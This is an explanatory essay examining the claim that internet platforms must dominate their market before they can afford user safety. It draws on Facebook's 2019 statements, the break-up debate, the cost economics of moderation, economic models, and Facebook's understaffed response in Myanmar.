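# The argument that companies must dominate their market before they can afford safety

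## What is the argument, and who has made it?

Some leaders of large internet platforms argue that only a very large and profitable company can pay to keep its users safe. On this view, growth has to come first because it brings in the money that later pays for safety. The argument is mostly about security and content moderation (finding, reviewing and acting on posts or accounts that break a platform's rules). Some AI companies similarly argue that they must stay at the frontier, among the builders of the most capable models, to fund and carry out safety work.

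Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made the argument several times in 2019. On 10 May he told the broadcaster France 2 that Facebook's safety budget for the year was bigger than the company's whole revenue when it went public in 2012. He said a lot of that was because "we've been able to build a successful business that can now support that" (TheWrap, *Mark Zuckerberg Strikes Back at Critics*). NBC Bay Area has the same quotation but describes the interview as heavily dubbed, so the wording may not be exact. In July he told staff that Twitter could not do as good a job as Facebook because "they can't put in the investment". He added, to laughter, that Facebook's safety spending was larger than Twitter's entire revenue. The remarks became public on 1 October, when the journalist Casey Newton published the leaked recordings in The Verge (Newton 2019, *Read the full transcript of Mark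 Zuckerberg's leaked internal Facebook meetings*).

Zuckerberg did not say how much Facebook spent on safety in either comparison. Companies decide for themselves which money and staff to count as safety and security spending, so they count different things, and the figures are seldom audited. A better measure of effort is the safety share, which is safety spending divided by revenue in the same year. Zuckerberg instead compared Facebook's 2019 safety spending with its revenue seven years earlier and with another company's revenue. The comparison with Facebook's earlier revenue is impressive mainly because the company had grown so much. A company whose revenue has grown tenfold can match its old revenue by spending a tenth of its new revenue.

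### The call to break up Facebook

Zuckerberg was answering people who wanted to split his company. One was Elizabeth Warren, a US senator then running for the Democratic presidential nomination, who published *Here's How We Can Break Up Big Tech* on 8 March 2019 (Warren, 2019). She proposed that any company with global revenue of $25 billion or more that runs a marketplace, exchange or platform for third parties should have to give up its own businesses that trade there. She also promised to appoint regulators who would undo past mergers, including Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp.

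Warren took the opposite view to Zuckerberg's, arguing that competition makes platforms safer. With fewer rivals, she argued, the big companies did not have to compete hard over privacy. If Instagram and WhatsApp were independent, they would put pressure on Facebook to treat its users better. Her case is weaker on foreign interference in elections. She listed it among the hard problems on which more competition would allow some progress, but her only explanation was that users with more options can put more pressure on a company.

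Chris Hughes, who had co-founded Facebook at Harvard and left a decade before, joined her on 9 May, the day before the France 2 interview. Hughes (2019), in *It's Time to Break Up Facebook*, blamed the company for sloppy privacy practices and for a slow response to Russian agents, violent rhetoric and fake news. He thought Zuckerberg's focus on growth had caused these problems by leading him to "sacrifice security and civility for clicks" (quoted in WHYY's *Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes*). According to Gizmodo Australia, Hughes also called for an independent government agency to regulate technology companies, and he described Facebook as so big that it could ignore almost any outside accountability.

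Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who ran Facebook's global affairs and communications, published the company's reply that Saturday in the same newspaper, the New York Times. In *Breaking Up Facebook Is Not the Answer*, Clegg (2019) used the same budget comparison as Zuckerberg and called spending on that level "pretty much impossible for a smaller company". He wrote that a break-up would not make election interference and privacy problems go away, and that fixing them took significant resources and strong new rules.

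Zuckerberg gave his fullest public version of the argument on 26 June, in a conversation with the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein at the Aspen Ideas Festival. CNN's *Mark Zuckerberg makes the case for not breaking up Facebook* (2019) reports him saying that Facebook's work "would not have been possible" at a smaller scale. He said the company could build a defensive system once and then apply it to Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Twitter and Reddit also had to deal with misinformation and election interference, he said, and the companies created by a break-up would face the same problems while being "much less equipped to deal with them". CNN also quotes him attributing the new systems to the fact that "we are a successful company and are large", which does not separate the effect of profit from that of size. In July he went further, telling his staff that a break-up would make election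 interference and hate speech more likely because separate companies could not coordinate.

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, made the same argument at the Code Conference that June. TheWrap's *7 Code Conference Highlights* (2019) quotes him as saying that a split would probably make his life easier but would make it "exponentially more difficult" to keep Instagram safe. His colleague Andrew Bosworth added that owning Instagram and WhatsApp let Facebook share and combine data to address such problems. Facebook owned Instagram and employed Mosseri, so his agreement adds detail to Zuckerberg's case but is not independent support for it.

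People outside the company, including some who knew it well, were less persuaded. Wccftech's *Leaked Audio* paraphrases a tweet by Twitter's Brandon Borman, who answered the leaked remark by saying that it wasn't about money. Warren replied that giant companies like Facebook "repeatedly fumble their responsibility to protect our democracy" (SiliconANGLE, 2019). Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, thought critics blamed the company for a good deal of ordinary human nastiness but still favoured a break-up, according to Digital Trends' *Facebook gets a bad rap, former exec says* (2019). In BNN Bloomberg's *Breaking up tech firms may not fix issues* (2019), Instagram's founders, Kevin Systrom and Mike Krieger, respond to Warren's plan by asking the government to decide which problem it wants to solve before it splits up any company. That seems right, and it limits the force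 of Zuckerberg's reply. If the aim of a break-up is lower advertising prices or more start-ups, a smaller safety budget is at most a drawback to weigh against those gains.

### Scale, profit and dominance

The money in question pays for what platforms call integrity work, or trust and safety, which covers the engineering, policy and review work needed to fight spam, fraud, manipulation and harmful content. Zuckerberg told his staff that more than 30,000 people were moderating content for Facebook and that users shared over 100 billion items a day, including private messages. That is more than three million items a day for each moderator. People can review only a small fraction of them, so software has to do most of the sorting. Mike Schroepfer, then the chief technology officer, described one such tool at the same meeting. Once a reviewer labels a picture as particularly awful, near-duplicate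 detection finds pictures that closely resemble it, so nobody has to look at every copy.

Building a detector of that kind is largely a fixed cost, one that does not rise with the number of users, so a company with two billion users can spread it over far more people than a company with twenty million can. Spending on reviewers does rise with use, because more posts in more languages require more people to read them. Zuckerberg's remark about building a defence once and using it everywhere therefore applies much more to the detector than to the reviewers.

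The 2019 statements tend to blur the differences between scale, profit and dominance. Scale is the number of users or the volume of activity a company serves. Profit is what remains of its revenue after costs. Dominance is a market position in which users and advertisers cannot easily leave a company, and a company can be dominant in this economic sense even if no court has found that it has a monopoly. Hughes was describing dominance when he wrote that people who want to quit Facebook "don't have any meaningful alternative", as quoted in MediaPost's *Facebook Cofounder Wants Government To Regulate Social Media*.

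Network effects are the usual explanation of how scale leads to dominance. A service has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. People join the network where their friends already are, and anyone who leaves loses touch with them, so a lead in users tends to grow. Zuckerberg gave his staff a counterexample. He said that on the standard account of network effects, Facebook should have had no chance against Myspace in 2006. Myspace had 100 million users to Facebook's 10 million and was growing faster, but its users left.

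Clegg's reply to Hughes depends on the same distinction, although he does not draw it. He credits Facebook's size with making the safety budget possible, and in the same article he denies that Facebook is a monopoly. He wrote that each of its products had at least three or four competitors with hundreds of millions of users, and that the company took only about 20% of US online advertising. (A US court ruled in 2025 that Meta, as Facebook is now called, holds no monopoly.) These claims are consistent, but they show that Facebook's leaders claimed the benefits of scale and profit while denying dominance. Their public argument was therefore weaker than the claim that a company must dominate its market before it can afford safety. If Clegg was right about the competition, Facebook itself paid for a huge safety operation without dominating any market.

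### Four premises

Set out in full, the argument that a company should dominate first and become safe later needs four claims:

1. Safety has large costs that small firms cannot bear.
2. Dominance supplies the money.
3. A dominant firm will spend that money on safety.
4. The harm done in the meantime is acceptable, or the company can repair it afterwards.

Zuckerberg's comparison with Twitter supports the claim about cost, but it leaves out that a smaller platform has less to police as well as less money. He half conceded this to his staff ("we're operating on a bigger scale") before insisting that Twitter faced the same types of problem, which may well be true. Whether a small firm can cope depends on how quickly the cost of adequate protection falls, compared with revenue, as a platform gets smaller. If nearly all the expense is detectors, the cost hardly falls and the small firm is in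 trouble. If it is nearly all reviewers, cost and revenue shrink more or less together. Borman's answer suggests that Twitter's difficulties may have had causes that more money would not have removed.

Both sides agreed that large platforms had money for safety in 2019. It is more doubtful that the money came from their dominance, for the reason Clegg gives in his own article. Money for safety can also come from investors, since a start-up lives on their money for years and can spend some of it on moderation if they agree.

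Zuckerberg and his critics disagreed mainly about whether a dominant firm will spend its money on safety. Users who cannot leave provide dependable revenue, but they also cannot punish the company for neglecting them, which weakens one of the main reasons to spend that revenue on safety. Hughes and Warren both built their cases on this. A defender of Facebook has to name something else that makes a dominant company spend, and one of the two possibilities in Zuckerberg's talks to his staff is his voting control of the company. He told them about a decision to show people more from friends and family, which cut viral video watching by 50 million hours a day. For that and other reasons, he said, Facebook lost $100 billion of market value in a single day, and he doubted whether he could have made the change, or kept his job, without control. But a founder's voting control does not depend on market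 position, since the founder of a small company can have it too.

The other candidate is politics. Zuckerberg warned that if Facebook did not help address the problems and put a regulatory framework in place, people would grow angrier until they decided to "take a hammer to the whole thing". On that account, the threat of a break-up was part of what kept the company investing. Facebook was also asking for regulation in public. Katz (2019), in *Zuckerberg Vows Facebook Will Work With Governments on Hate Speech*, reports that Zuckerberg called in the France 2 interview for a public process to decide what content is unacceptable. Clegg paired resources with rules in the same sentence. If governments had required large platforms to spend on safety, nobody would need to trust a dominant firm to do so voluntarily, and the case for dominance would rest only on ability to pay.

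Nobody in the 2019 exchange openly defended the claim that harm can wait. A company can repair some harms, for example by restoring a hacked account or paying back a defrauded user. But later spending does not undo a foreign influence campaign during an election, or the violent rhetoric and leaked personal data that Hughes complained about. The claim also assumes that safety came late because the money came late. Mosseri's side needs that assumption, but his own remarks count against it. He ran Facebook's News Feed, the main stream of posts that users see, during the 2016 election. In an interview that the radio station WKMS (2019) carried, he said that in the early days people at Facebook were "under-focused and somewhat naive" about the harm that can come from connecting people at scale, and that they had invested far more on one side than on the other. CBS News' *Instagram head says they're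 "rethinking the whole experience" of the platform* quotes him regretting that he was not "more invested in safety and integrity issues earlier". An executive looking back may prefer to admit naivety than indifference, so these remarks are weak evidence about motives. They are better evidence that a lack of money did not delay the work, because he mentioned no shortage of funds in either one, though it would have been a more comfortable excuse.

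### Weak and strong versions, defence and advice

The weak version of the argument is that, other things being equal, a richer company can do more safety work. Hardly anyone disputes this, and Warren and Hughes did not need to. The strong version is that a company cannot protect its users adequately unless it dominates its market. Zuckerberg's remark at Aspen comes closest to the strong version, because "would not have been possible" is a claim about necessity. Even there, he was talking about scale and about Facebook's own defences for a network with 2.38 billion monthly users. A smaller company plausibly could not have built those defences, but the strong version also requires that a smaller company would have needed them.

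The argument also serves different purposes for different audiences. When made to legislators, it defends an existing giant by saying that Facebook is already large, that its size pays for protection, and that a split would weaken that protection. A start-up founder who hears the same argument is being advised to grow first and attend to safety once the company has won. Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, accepted the defence but rejected the advice. O'Reilly (2019), in *Making Facebook a scapegoat is a mistake*, wrote that Clegg's response pretty much summed up his own opinions, and that breaking up Facebook might make it harder for the company to work on disinformation and privacy. Friends had assumed he would side with Hughes because he was a known critic of blitzscaling, the strategy of growing at top speed to capture a market before anyone else does.

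The advice depends on more assumptions than the defence does. A legislator deciding in 2019 whether to split Facebook could treat the harms of the previous decade as past, since no decision would undo them, but a founder deciding whether to postpone safety must count the harms that delay could cause. The founder must also consider that most start-ups that try to dominate a market never do. A company that postpones safety and then fails has done the harm without earning the money that was supposed to make up for it. If ten rivals follow the advice at once, the users of all ten go without protection while the companies compete, and at most one or two of the companies reach the dominant position that was meant to pay for that protection.

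Zuckerberg's recorded words support the defence. Each time, he was arguing against a break-up, and in none of these statements did he tell young companies to put safety off. That advice is only implied, chiefly in his France 2 remark that a successful business "can now support" the safety budget. If the dubbing preserved the word "now", the remark suggests that the business had to come first and the protection afterwards. Mosseri's recollections fit that order, but not the idea that Facebook had no choice about it.

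## Does safety become cheaper per user as a platform grows?

When Zuckerberg told his staff that Twitter could not put in the investment, he was assuming that good protection costs a small platform more per user than a large one. That is true of some safety work and false of the rest. Let F be the yearly fixed cost, N the number of users, and v the cost that each user adds. Then:

cost per user = F/N + v

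Growth lowers the fixed cost per user, F/N, but not the variable cost per user, v. A large platform's advantage therefore depends on how much of its safety spending is fixed and whether v stays the same as the platform grows.

### Which costs are fixed

Detection software is the clearest fixed cost. One common kind, hash matching, reduces each uploaded picture to a short code and compares it with the codes for known images of child sexual abuse. *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, estimates that building such a system costs between £17,000 and £339,000. At the low end, an engineer and other staff spend about two months connecting a bought-in service. At the high end, they spend eighteen months and are paid double the median wage. Maintenance adds a quarter of the building cost each year.

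The high estimate for building comes to £4.84 per user for a service with 70,000 users, 48p with 700,000, and about 5p with 7 million. Software, hardware and access to the lists cost more on a bigger service, but Ofcom's theoretical maximum for a service that reaches the whole UK population is £1 million a year, or roughly 1.5p a person. Google told Ofcom that such general estimates could not be reliable, and Meta and other companies thought some of them were too low. But the estimates would have to be very wrong for the cost per user not to fall as a service grows.

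Platforms also use classifiers, programs that flag posts likely to break a rule. Revealing Reality's *Potential impact of the Online Safety Bill* (2024), a study of ten companies for the UK government, describes a large gaming company that asked an outside supplier about AI moderation for its chat. The supplier quoted £450,000, and five developers would have needed three to four months to install the system. But suppliers can also charge by use, which turns a fixed cost into part of v. A pornography company told Revealing Reality that scanning for underage material cost 5p to 20p per item, though the origin of that figure is unclear. A gaming company was quoted 10p per age check, which would come to £35 million for its 350 million existing accounts. A supplier would probably discount an order of that size, but the bill would still grow with the number of accounts.

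Writing the rules is mostly a fixed cost, since a ban on selling drugs takes about as long to draft for a million users as for a billion. Ofcom's *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023) describes preparation that also includes writing detailed guidelines for moderators and training moderators and classifiers. Guidelines get longer as unforeseen cases turn up, and larger platforms encounter more of these cases.

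The work of human review grows with use. Reviewers normally see only the posts that a classifier or a user has flagged, and flagged posts often stay up until a reviewer reaches them. If the number of users doubles and they behave as before, the company needs twice as many reviewers to keep the wait the same. The 30,000 people Zuckerberg mentioned to his staff in 2019 were everyone who worked on safety and security at Facebook, and only about half of them reviewed content. That is roughly one reviewer for every 159,000 of its 2.38 billion monthly users. At Ofcom's lower estimate of £38,430 a year to employ a moderator, review would cost about 24p per user per year. The true figure may well be lower, because some platforms outsource the work to places where pay is lower.

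A company can also lower v by letting the review queue grow. Platforms use software to put the worst posts first, so each extra reviewer deals with less harmful material than the last, and Ofcom notes that companies may see diminishing returns from hiring more reviewers. A low cost per user can therefore mean either that review is efficient or that people wait longer for it. Similarly, more removals bring more appeals, and a company can save money by answering them with a form letter.

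Languages and countries are harder to fit into the formula. A platform that adds users in a language it already covers can reuse the same translated rules and classifier. Each new language adds a fixed cost, because the platform must pay for both again and find reviewers who can read the posts. Suppose, for illustration, that minimal coverage of a language costs $2 million a year. With 40 million users that is 5 cents per user, but with 400,000 it is $5. Companies tend to start with the big languages, so a platform that grows by spreading into smaller ones gains less from its size than its total number of users suggests.

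The amount of investigative work depends more on the number of attackers than on the number of users. Tracing a fraud ring or a foreign influence campaign takes about as much work on a platform with ten million users as on one with a billion. A larger platform can therefore spend less per user on investigations, provided it does not attract proportionately more attackers.

Government estimates suggest that moderation is the expensive part. In its *Online Safety Act enactment impact assessment*, the UK technology department (DSIT) expected extra content moderation to cost businesses between £1.34 billion and £2.5 billion over ten years, compared with £13 million to £43 million for risk assessments. But a cost that recurs every year doesn't necessarily grow with use, since a classifier needs maintenance however many people post.

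### An invented example

An imaginary platform has fixed safety costs of $50 million a year, an added cost of $0.50 per user, and revenue of $10 per user. These figures are invented.

| Users | Fixed cost per user (F/N) | Added cost per user (v) | Total per user | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $5.00 | $0.50 | $5.50 | 55% |
| 100 million | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 | 10% |
| 1 billion | $0.05 | $0.50 | $0.55 | 5.5% |
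| 1 billion, with a higher v | $0.05 | $1.00 | $1.05 | 10.5% |

The safety share falls by 45 percentage points as the platform grows from 10 million users to 100 million, but by only another 4.5 points as it grows from 100 million to a billion. The platform therefore makes most of the saving long before it dominates its market.

The turning point is at F/v users, which is 100 million in the example. At that size the fixed cost per user equals v, so the total cost per user is 2v. Further growth can cut that total by at most half, because it cannot fall below v. The turning point rises with F and falls with v.

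In the last row of the table, v doubles because a larger platform attracts more attackers and covers more languages. The platform with a billion users then spends a slightly larger share of its revenue on safety than the one with 100 million. An increase in v to $0.95 would be enough to cancel the larger platform's advantage. If v doubled with every tenfold increase in users from 100 million upwards, safety would cost least per user at about 250 million users, around 86 cents, and the cost per user would rise with further growth.

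The small platform's position looks hopeless at 10 million users because the example gives it the same $50 million of fixed costs as the giant. This supports Zuckerberg's argument, though a small platform may not need to spend that much. The software engineer Dan Luu makes this objection in *Diseconomies of scale*, responding to Zuckerberg's later remark that he could not have had 10,000 or 40,000 moderators when he was starting Facebook in his dorm room. Luu replies that Facebook did not need them then, and that services larger than Facebook was in those days manage well with one moderator, often part-time. CCP, a competition research centre at the University of East Anglia, has suggested that small platforms could share tools or reuse what larger services know about repeat offenders. If measures like these cut the small platform's fixed costs to $5 million, its safety share would fall from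 55% to 10%.

### Does each user cost more on a larger platform?

Luu thinks moderation gets worse as platforms grow because bigger platforms are more attractive targets, their users find it harder to get mistakes corrected, and more of their users disagree about what the rules should be. His evidence is mainly personal observation. He saw bitcoin scams run from hijacked accounts on Facebook all year round, but had never seen one on the small technology forum lobste.rs, and its head moderator knew of none. In a poll of his Twitter followers, only 2.6% thought that huge companies' platforms had the best moderation and fraud filtering.

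This evidence is thin because Luu's followers are not typical users, and he admits that small platforms vary more and that he is choosing good ones. His comparison also doesn't separate the cost of safety from the effort a platform makes, since a platform full of scams may be hard to protect or may be spending too little. Still, scammers plausibly prefer an audience of two billion to one of twenty thousand, which alone would raise v.

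Size also rules out some methods. According to an essay on scale in the magazine Logic, the largest platforms carry far too much material for moderators to check every post before it appears. A small forum can do that, or can rely on a few volunteers who know the regulars. The volunteers' unpaid work keeps the company's v close to zero.

The best-known statement of the difficulty is *Masnick's Impossibility Theorem* (2019), by Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt. Masnick argues that content moderation at scale is impossible to do well. He borrowed the name from the economist Kenneth Arrow's result that no voting system perfectly reflects what the public wants. A digest of the post includes his longer wording, that moderation will always frustrate very large segments of the population.

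One difficulty is volume. Facebook handles 100 billion items a day, so a system that judged 99.9% of them correctly would still make 100 million mistakes daily. A platform a thousandth of the size, with the same accuracy, would make 100,000 mistakes among a thousandth of the users. The larger platform's mistakes would be more newsworthy, but each user's chance of suffering one would be the same on both.

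Disagreement over what the rules mean is a deeper problem, because it can get worse as a platform grows. Luu's *Why it's impossible to agree on what's allowed* uses an online game by David Turner that asks players which things break the rule "no vehicles in the park". Players disagree even about that. A forum for model-railway enthusiasts can attract people who like its rules and lose those who don't, but a platform that wants everyone as a user can't resolve disagreement that way.

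In a thread called *Masnick's Impossibility Theorem* on the forum Tildes, an anonymous commenter argued that moderation is like any other legal system, and that legal systems do not collapse at scale and have robust ways of dealing with their own mistakes. This is a good argument against the view that size makes decent moderation hopeless. It is weaker as a defence of economies of scale, because courts correct their mistakes by paying people to hear cases again, and a country with ten times the population needs roughly ten times as many hearings. A platform that copied them would have a high v.

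In the passage that Daring Fireball's *Masnick's Impossibility Theorem* (2023) quotes, Masnick accepts that companies can do better but objects to politicians and journalists who expect a standard nobody can reach. Techdirt's *Facebook AI Moderation Continues To Suck Because Moderation At Scale Is Impossible* (2021) repeats that the point is to set expectations. The theorem, if correct, is a problem for Zuckerberg's argument, because it implies that scale is the source of the problem. It also gives little support to breaking up Facebook, since a third of the company would still have had hundreds of millions of users who disagreed with one another.

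### How AI has changed the costs

People have long cited Facebook's size as a reason to automate moderation. *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* says that people often treat AI moderation as inevitable on platforms that large, and questions whether it would be right even if it worked. Language models could make moderation cheaper for small platforms as well. A conventional classifier needs labelled examples and engineers to train it. A language model can apply a written rule to a post, so a platform can rent one, pay per post, and avoid much of the fixed cost.

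How much software saves on review depends on its price and accuracy. Ofcom's lower estimate for a moderator is £20 an hour. If a moderator takes thirty seconds over a post, each decision costs about 17p, which is within the 5p to 20p per item that the pornography company reported for automated scanning in 2023. At those prices, software saves little. A model that judges posts for much less would lower v for platforms of every size, unless it made so many mistakes that the savings were spent on appeals.

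Attackers can use the same models. A spammer will target a platform if the expected gain, which grows with the number of people reached, exceeds the cost of getting in. When someone had to write every fake application and plausible post by hand, a forum with two thousand members was often not worth attacking. If software does the writing, an attack costs less, and obscurity no longer protects small platforms.

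Kyle Kingsbury, whom Willison (2025) quotes, suspected that spammers were using a language model to study a server on the social network Mastodon, write a convincing application for an account, and then post links to market research reports. Screening applicants properly took more time and emotional energy than he had, and a mistaken rejection would shut a real person out of the community. "I don’t know how to run a community forum in this future", he wrote.

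The other case is Digg, a link-sharing site that relaunched and soon filled with bots. Digg reported that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors, but that "none of it was enough". Discourse's *The Digg lesson* (2026) blames weak checks on new accounts, loose limits on how fast an account could post, and reliance on manual review. Discourse makes forum software, so it has a commercial reason to think better software would have helped, though its diagnosis may still be right.

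These anecdotes do not establish what has happened to v across the industry, but they weaken Luu's case that small platforms have an easier time because few people want to attack them. If AI keeps making attacks cheaper, even a small platform will need decent defences from its first day, which raises its F. That would be a better argument for scale than the one Zuckerberg made in 2019, unless small platforms can rent defences as cheaply as attackers can rent their tools.

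### What the formal models imply

Economists have modeled how much a platform will moderate, and their models account for its size in different ways. Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2022), in *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*, imagine a fixed population whose posts range from 0 (mildest) to 1 (most extreme). A user at point x gains αx from posting, so extreme users enjoy posting most. Every user also gets a benefit from reading, here called w, minus some discomfort for each post more extreme than their own. The platform deletes every post above a cut-off, which drives away the people who wrote those posts but makes reading more pleasant for milder users, some of whom then join.

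A platform funded by advertising wants as many users as possible. It moderates only if α is smaller than √(2w), and then sets the cut-off at √(2w). In one of Liu and colleagues' illustrations, α is 0.2 and w is 0.25, and an unmoderated platform attracts only the most extreme 47% of the population. Deleting all content above 0.71 loses the most extreme 29% but brings in everyone else, leaving the platform with 71%. A subscription platform would set the cut-off at 0.41, because it can charge a smaller, less extreme group for a more pleasant platform. The model predicts that advertising platforms moderate more often but less strictly. A comparison of 103 real platforms was consistent with that, though Liu and colleagues do not call it conclusive.

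The model cannot show economies of scale, since it leaves out the cost of moderating and fixes the number of potential users. Its results on incentives are more useful. If advertisers pay more per user, the best cut-off does not change, so a richer platform moderates no more than a poorer one. When users do not much mind having posts removed, an advertising platform may even prefer an inaccurate detector to a perfect one that costs nothing, because mistakes let some extreme users stay and add to the audience. In a variant with network effects, moderation becomes less likely once those effects are strong, because users join to be with other users and the platform has less need to attract them by moderating. Strong network effects also make a platform dominant, so the variant counts against the idea that dominance leads to safety.

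Madio and Quinn (2025), in *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms*, come closer to Zuckerberg's view. Their model includes advertisers, who dislike appearing beside unsafe content. The platform earns ap − C(m), where a is the number of advertisers, p is the price each pays, and C(m) is the cost of moderating with strictness m, which runs from 0 to 1. The cost rises faster and faster as moderation gets stricter, but it does not depend on how much content the platform carries, so it falls entirely under F as defined above.

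The economic case for common ownership depends on how much moderation the platforms can share. Suppose one company owned two identical platforms and a single moderation system served both at no extra cost, as Zuckerberg said Facebook's systems did for Instagram. The company would earn 2ap − C(m), where ap is each platform's ad revenue and C(m) is the cost of moderating at strictness m. The most profitable strictness would be the same as for one platform with half the moderation cost. With parameters that Madio and Quinn use in their figures, and an advertiser loss from unsafe content of 0.4, it rises from 0.12 to 0.27. If each platform needs its own reviewers, the company earns 2(ap − C(m)), and the most profitable strictness stays at 0.12.

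Madio and Quinn also find that fiercer competition between two platforms tends to make both moderate less, because each is trying harder to attract users. This supports Zuckerberg against Warren, who expected competition to make platforms treat their users better. But in their model, even a monopolist does not moderate at all if users like unsafe content enough and advertisers do not mind it much.

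Researchers have tested whether moderation attracts or repels users. In an experiment described in *The Economics of Content Moderation*, Jiménez-Durán (2021) reported randomly chosen hateful posts to Twitter, which made Twitter more likely to remove them. The people who wrote the posts carried on as before, but the people they had attacked became more active. ProMarket's *The Economics of Content Moderation on Social Media* (2022) gives the increase as 13 minutes a week, or 13%, for users who had received hateful replies. In a second experiment, changing how much content users thought Twitter removed did not change their willingness to take a break from social media. The abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The economics of Twitter moderation* (2022) concludes that moderation marginally increases advertising revenue.

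Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz found in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* that after Germany began to fine platforms that failed to remove hateful posts, posts became less hateful and people used the moderated platforms more. If that extra use brings in revenue, the net cost of moderation per user is F/N + v − g, where g is the extra revenue per user. Some moderation could then pay for itself on a platform of any size, as long as F/N is small.

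Other evidence implies that g is negative. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube and concludes that platforms face a trade-off between curbing toxicity and increasing engagement. The results may be compatible, since removing an insult helps its target, while showing everyone less toxic content may make the platform duller for people who were only watching. Where the trade-off exists, moderation costs a platform advertising revenue as well as wages and software. Growth can spread the software cost over more users, but the lost advertising revenue grows with the audience.

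## Did Facebook's safety spending follow its dominance?

If a company has to win its market before it can afford safety, its safety spending should rise soon after the money arrives. Facebook had plenty of money by 2016. It made a net profit of $2.6 billion in the third quarter of that year and ended the year with $29 billion in cash and marketable securities (Facebook, 2017). It did not announce that it would double its safety staff until the autumn of 2017.

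### Before 2017

Facebook worked on safety while it was growing. By 2012 it was using PhotoDNA, a hash-matching tool for known images of child sexual abuse, and its engineers were adapting their anti-spam software for use in new products. These details come from May (2025), *Facebook boosted stock price, underfunded Instagram integrity, US FTC says at trial*, an account of testimony in the US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) monopoly case against Meta. Facebook also paid outside firms to review posts that users had reported. Former reviewers told Reuters, in *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018), that they often judged 1,000 or more items a day, sometimes in a few seconds each. Facebook replied that it set no quota.

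Software can recognise spam and known images without understanding a language. Facebook did much worse when someone had to read and understand a post.

In September 2021, Facebook's *Our Progress Addressing Challenges and Innovating Responsibly* conceded that the company had not dealt with safety early enough when developing products, and had instead made improvements after specific abuses. It said Facebook now put safety specialists on product teams from the start. A company describing its reforms has a reason to make the past look worse than the present, but the admission fits what Mosseri said in 2019. It also has more to do with how Facebook developed products than with how much it spent. Having a few specialists review a product before launch is cheap, and a company can do it without dominating its market.

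### Myanmar

In Myanmar, Facebook became dominant long before it had enough staff for the country. Only 1.1% of the population used the internet in 2012. The government opened the phone market to competition the next year, the price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2, and mobile operators let customers use Facebook without paying for data. Facebook had not planned this, according to Reuters, but it became the only site many people used. Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018) quotes Marzuki Darusman, who chaired a United Nations fact-finding mission, as saying that in Myanmar "social media is Facebook, and Facebook is social media".

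Some users posted calls for violence against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in mostly Buddhist Myanmar. Outsiders began to warn Facebook in 2013. That November, Aela Callan, an Australian film-maker studying online hate speech at Stanford, met a Facebook vice president. She told Reuters that he put her in touch with the company's project for spreading internet access, but with nobody who could deal with the problem. In July 2014, two men died in riots in Mandalay after a false accusation of rape spread on Facebook and elsewhere, and the government briefly blocked the site. Facebook then gave officials an email address for reporting false news. Chris Tun, a consultant who had helped arrange talks between the government and Facebook, said they had to translate the posts into English for the company. In 2015, two more people who knew the country gave talks at Facebook's headquarters about the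 danger.

Reuters traced the number of Burmese-speaking reviewers up to mid-2018. *On social media, cleaning up isn't easy*, by Kyaw Ye Lynn and Su Myat Mon, gives the count for November 2018.

| Date | Burmese-speaking reviewers | Users in Myanmar | Users per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 | – | – |
| 2015 | about 4 | 7.3 million | about 1.8 million |
| June 2018 | about 60 | 18 million | about 300,000 |
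| November 2018 | 99 | about 20 million | about 202,000 |

The June figure covers an office in Kuala Lumpur that the services firm Accenture ran for Facebook. It leaves out three Burmese speakers whom Facebook employed in Dublin that April. Even in November, Facebook had fewer reviewers per user for Myanmar than it had on average worldwide. Victoire Rio, who led the Myanmar Tech Accountability Network, put that average at one reviewer for every 115,000 users.

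Software did not fill the gap. Facebook's systems had trouble with the fonts in which people wrote Burmese, and its translation tool rendered a call for mass killing as a sentence about a rainbow. (Facebook said it used a different system to detect hate speech.)

The missing reviewers would have cost Facebook very little. Reuters found that reviewers in Kuala Lumpur earned about $850 to $1,000 a month, so sixty of them at the top rate would earn a total of $720,000 a year. Facebook's net income in 2017 was $15.9 billion, so on average it made $720,000 in under half an hour. Agency fees and managers would have added to the cost, but even ten times as much would have been trivial for Facebook.

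A lack of money therefore cannot explain why Facebook had about four Burmese-speaking reviewers in 2015. The company had little commercial reason to hire more. According to AdExchanger, it took in $21.20 per user in the United States and Canada in the third quarter of 2017, and a user in Myanmar presumably brought in far less. Facebook's dominance in rich countries gave it the money to hire more reviewers but no reason to spend it in Myanmar, where users had no alternative.

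In 2017 Myanmar's army drove some 700,000 Rohingya out of the country. The UN mission reported in August 2018 and held the military primarily responsible, according to Article 19, a free-expression group. CyberScoop reports that the mission also called Facebook a useful instrument for people seeking to spread hate. Silicon Republic quotes the mission as calling Facebook's response "slow and ineffective", though improved in the months before the report. The mission did not determine how far Facebook posts had led to violence, and called for an independent investigation. On the day the mission reported, Facebook banned the army's commander-in-chief, along with dozens of pages and accounts that almost 12 million people followed. Chris Sidoti, a member of the mission, described the company as "largely passive" at the height of the crisis in 2017, according to Gizmodo Australia.

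Facebook accepted much of this. NDTV reported that Facebook admitted that August, a day after the Reuters investigation appeared, that it had been "too slow". It had also hired BSR, a consultancy, to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. According to Facebook's summary, quoted in Columbia Journalism Review, the assessment found that before 2018 the company had not done enough to stop people using its platform to "foment division and incite offline violence". Facebook said the assessment also credited it with now taking the right corrective steps. In *Our human rights impact assessment of Facebook in Myanmar*, BSR praised Facebook for publishing the assessment in full. The criticism deserves more weight than the praise because Facebook was paying BSR.

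More reviewers could have removed a good deal of incitement, even if they might not have stopped an army. In August 2018 Reuters and the Human Rights Center at Berkeley's law school found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking the Rohingya or other Muslims still on Facebook, some of them six years old. Facebook said all the examples Reuters sent broke its rules.

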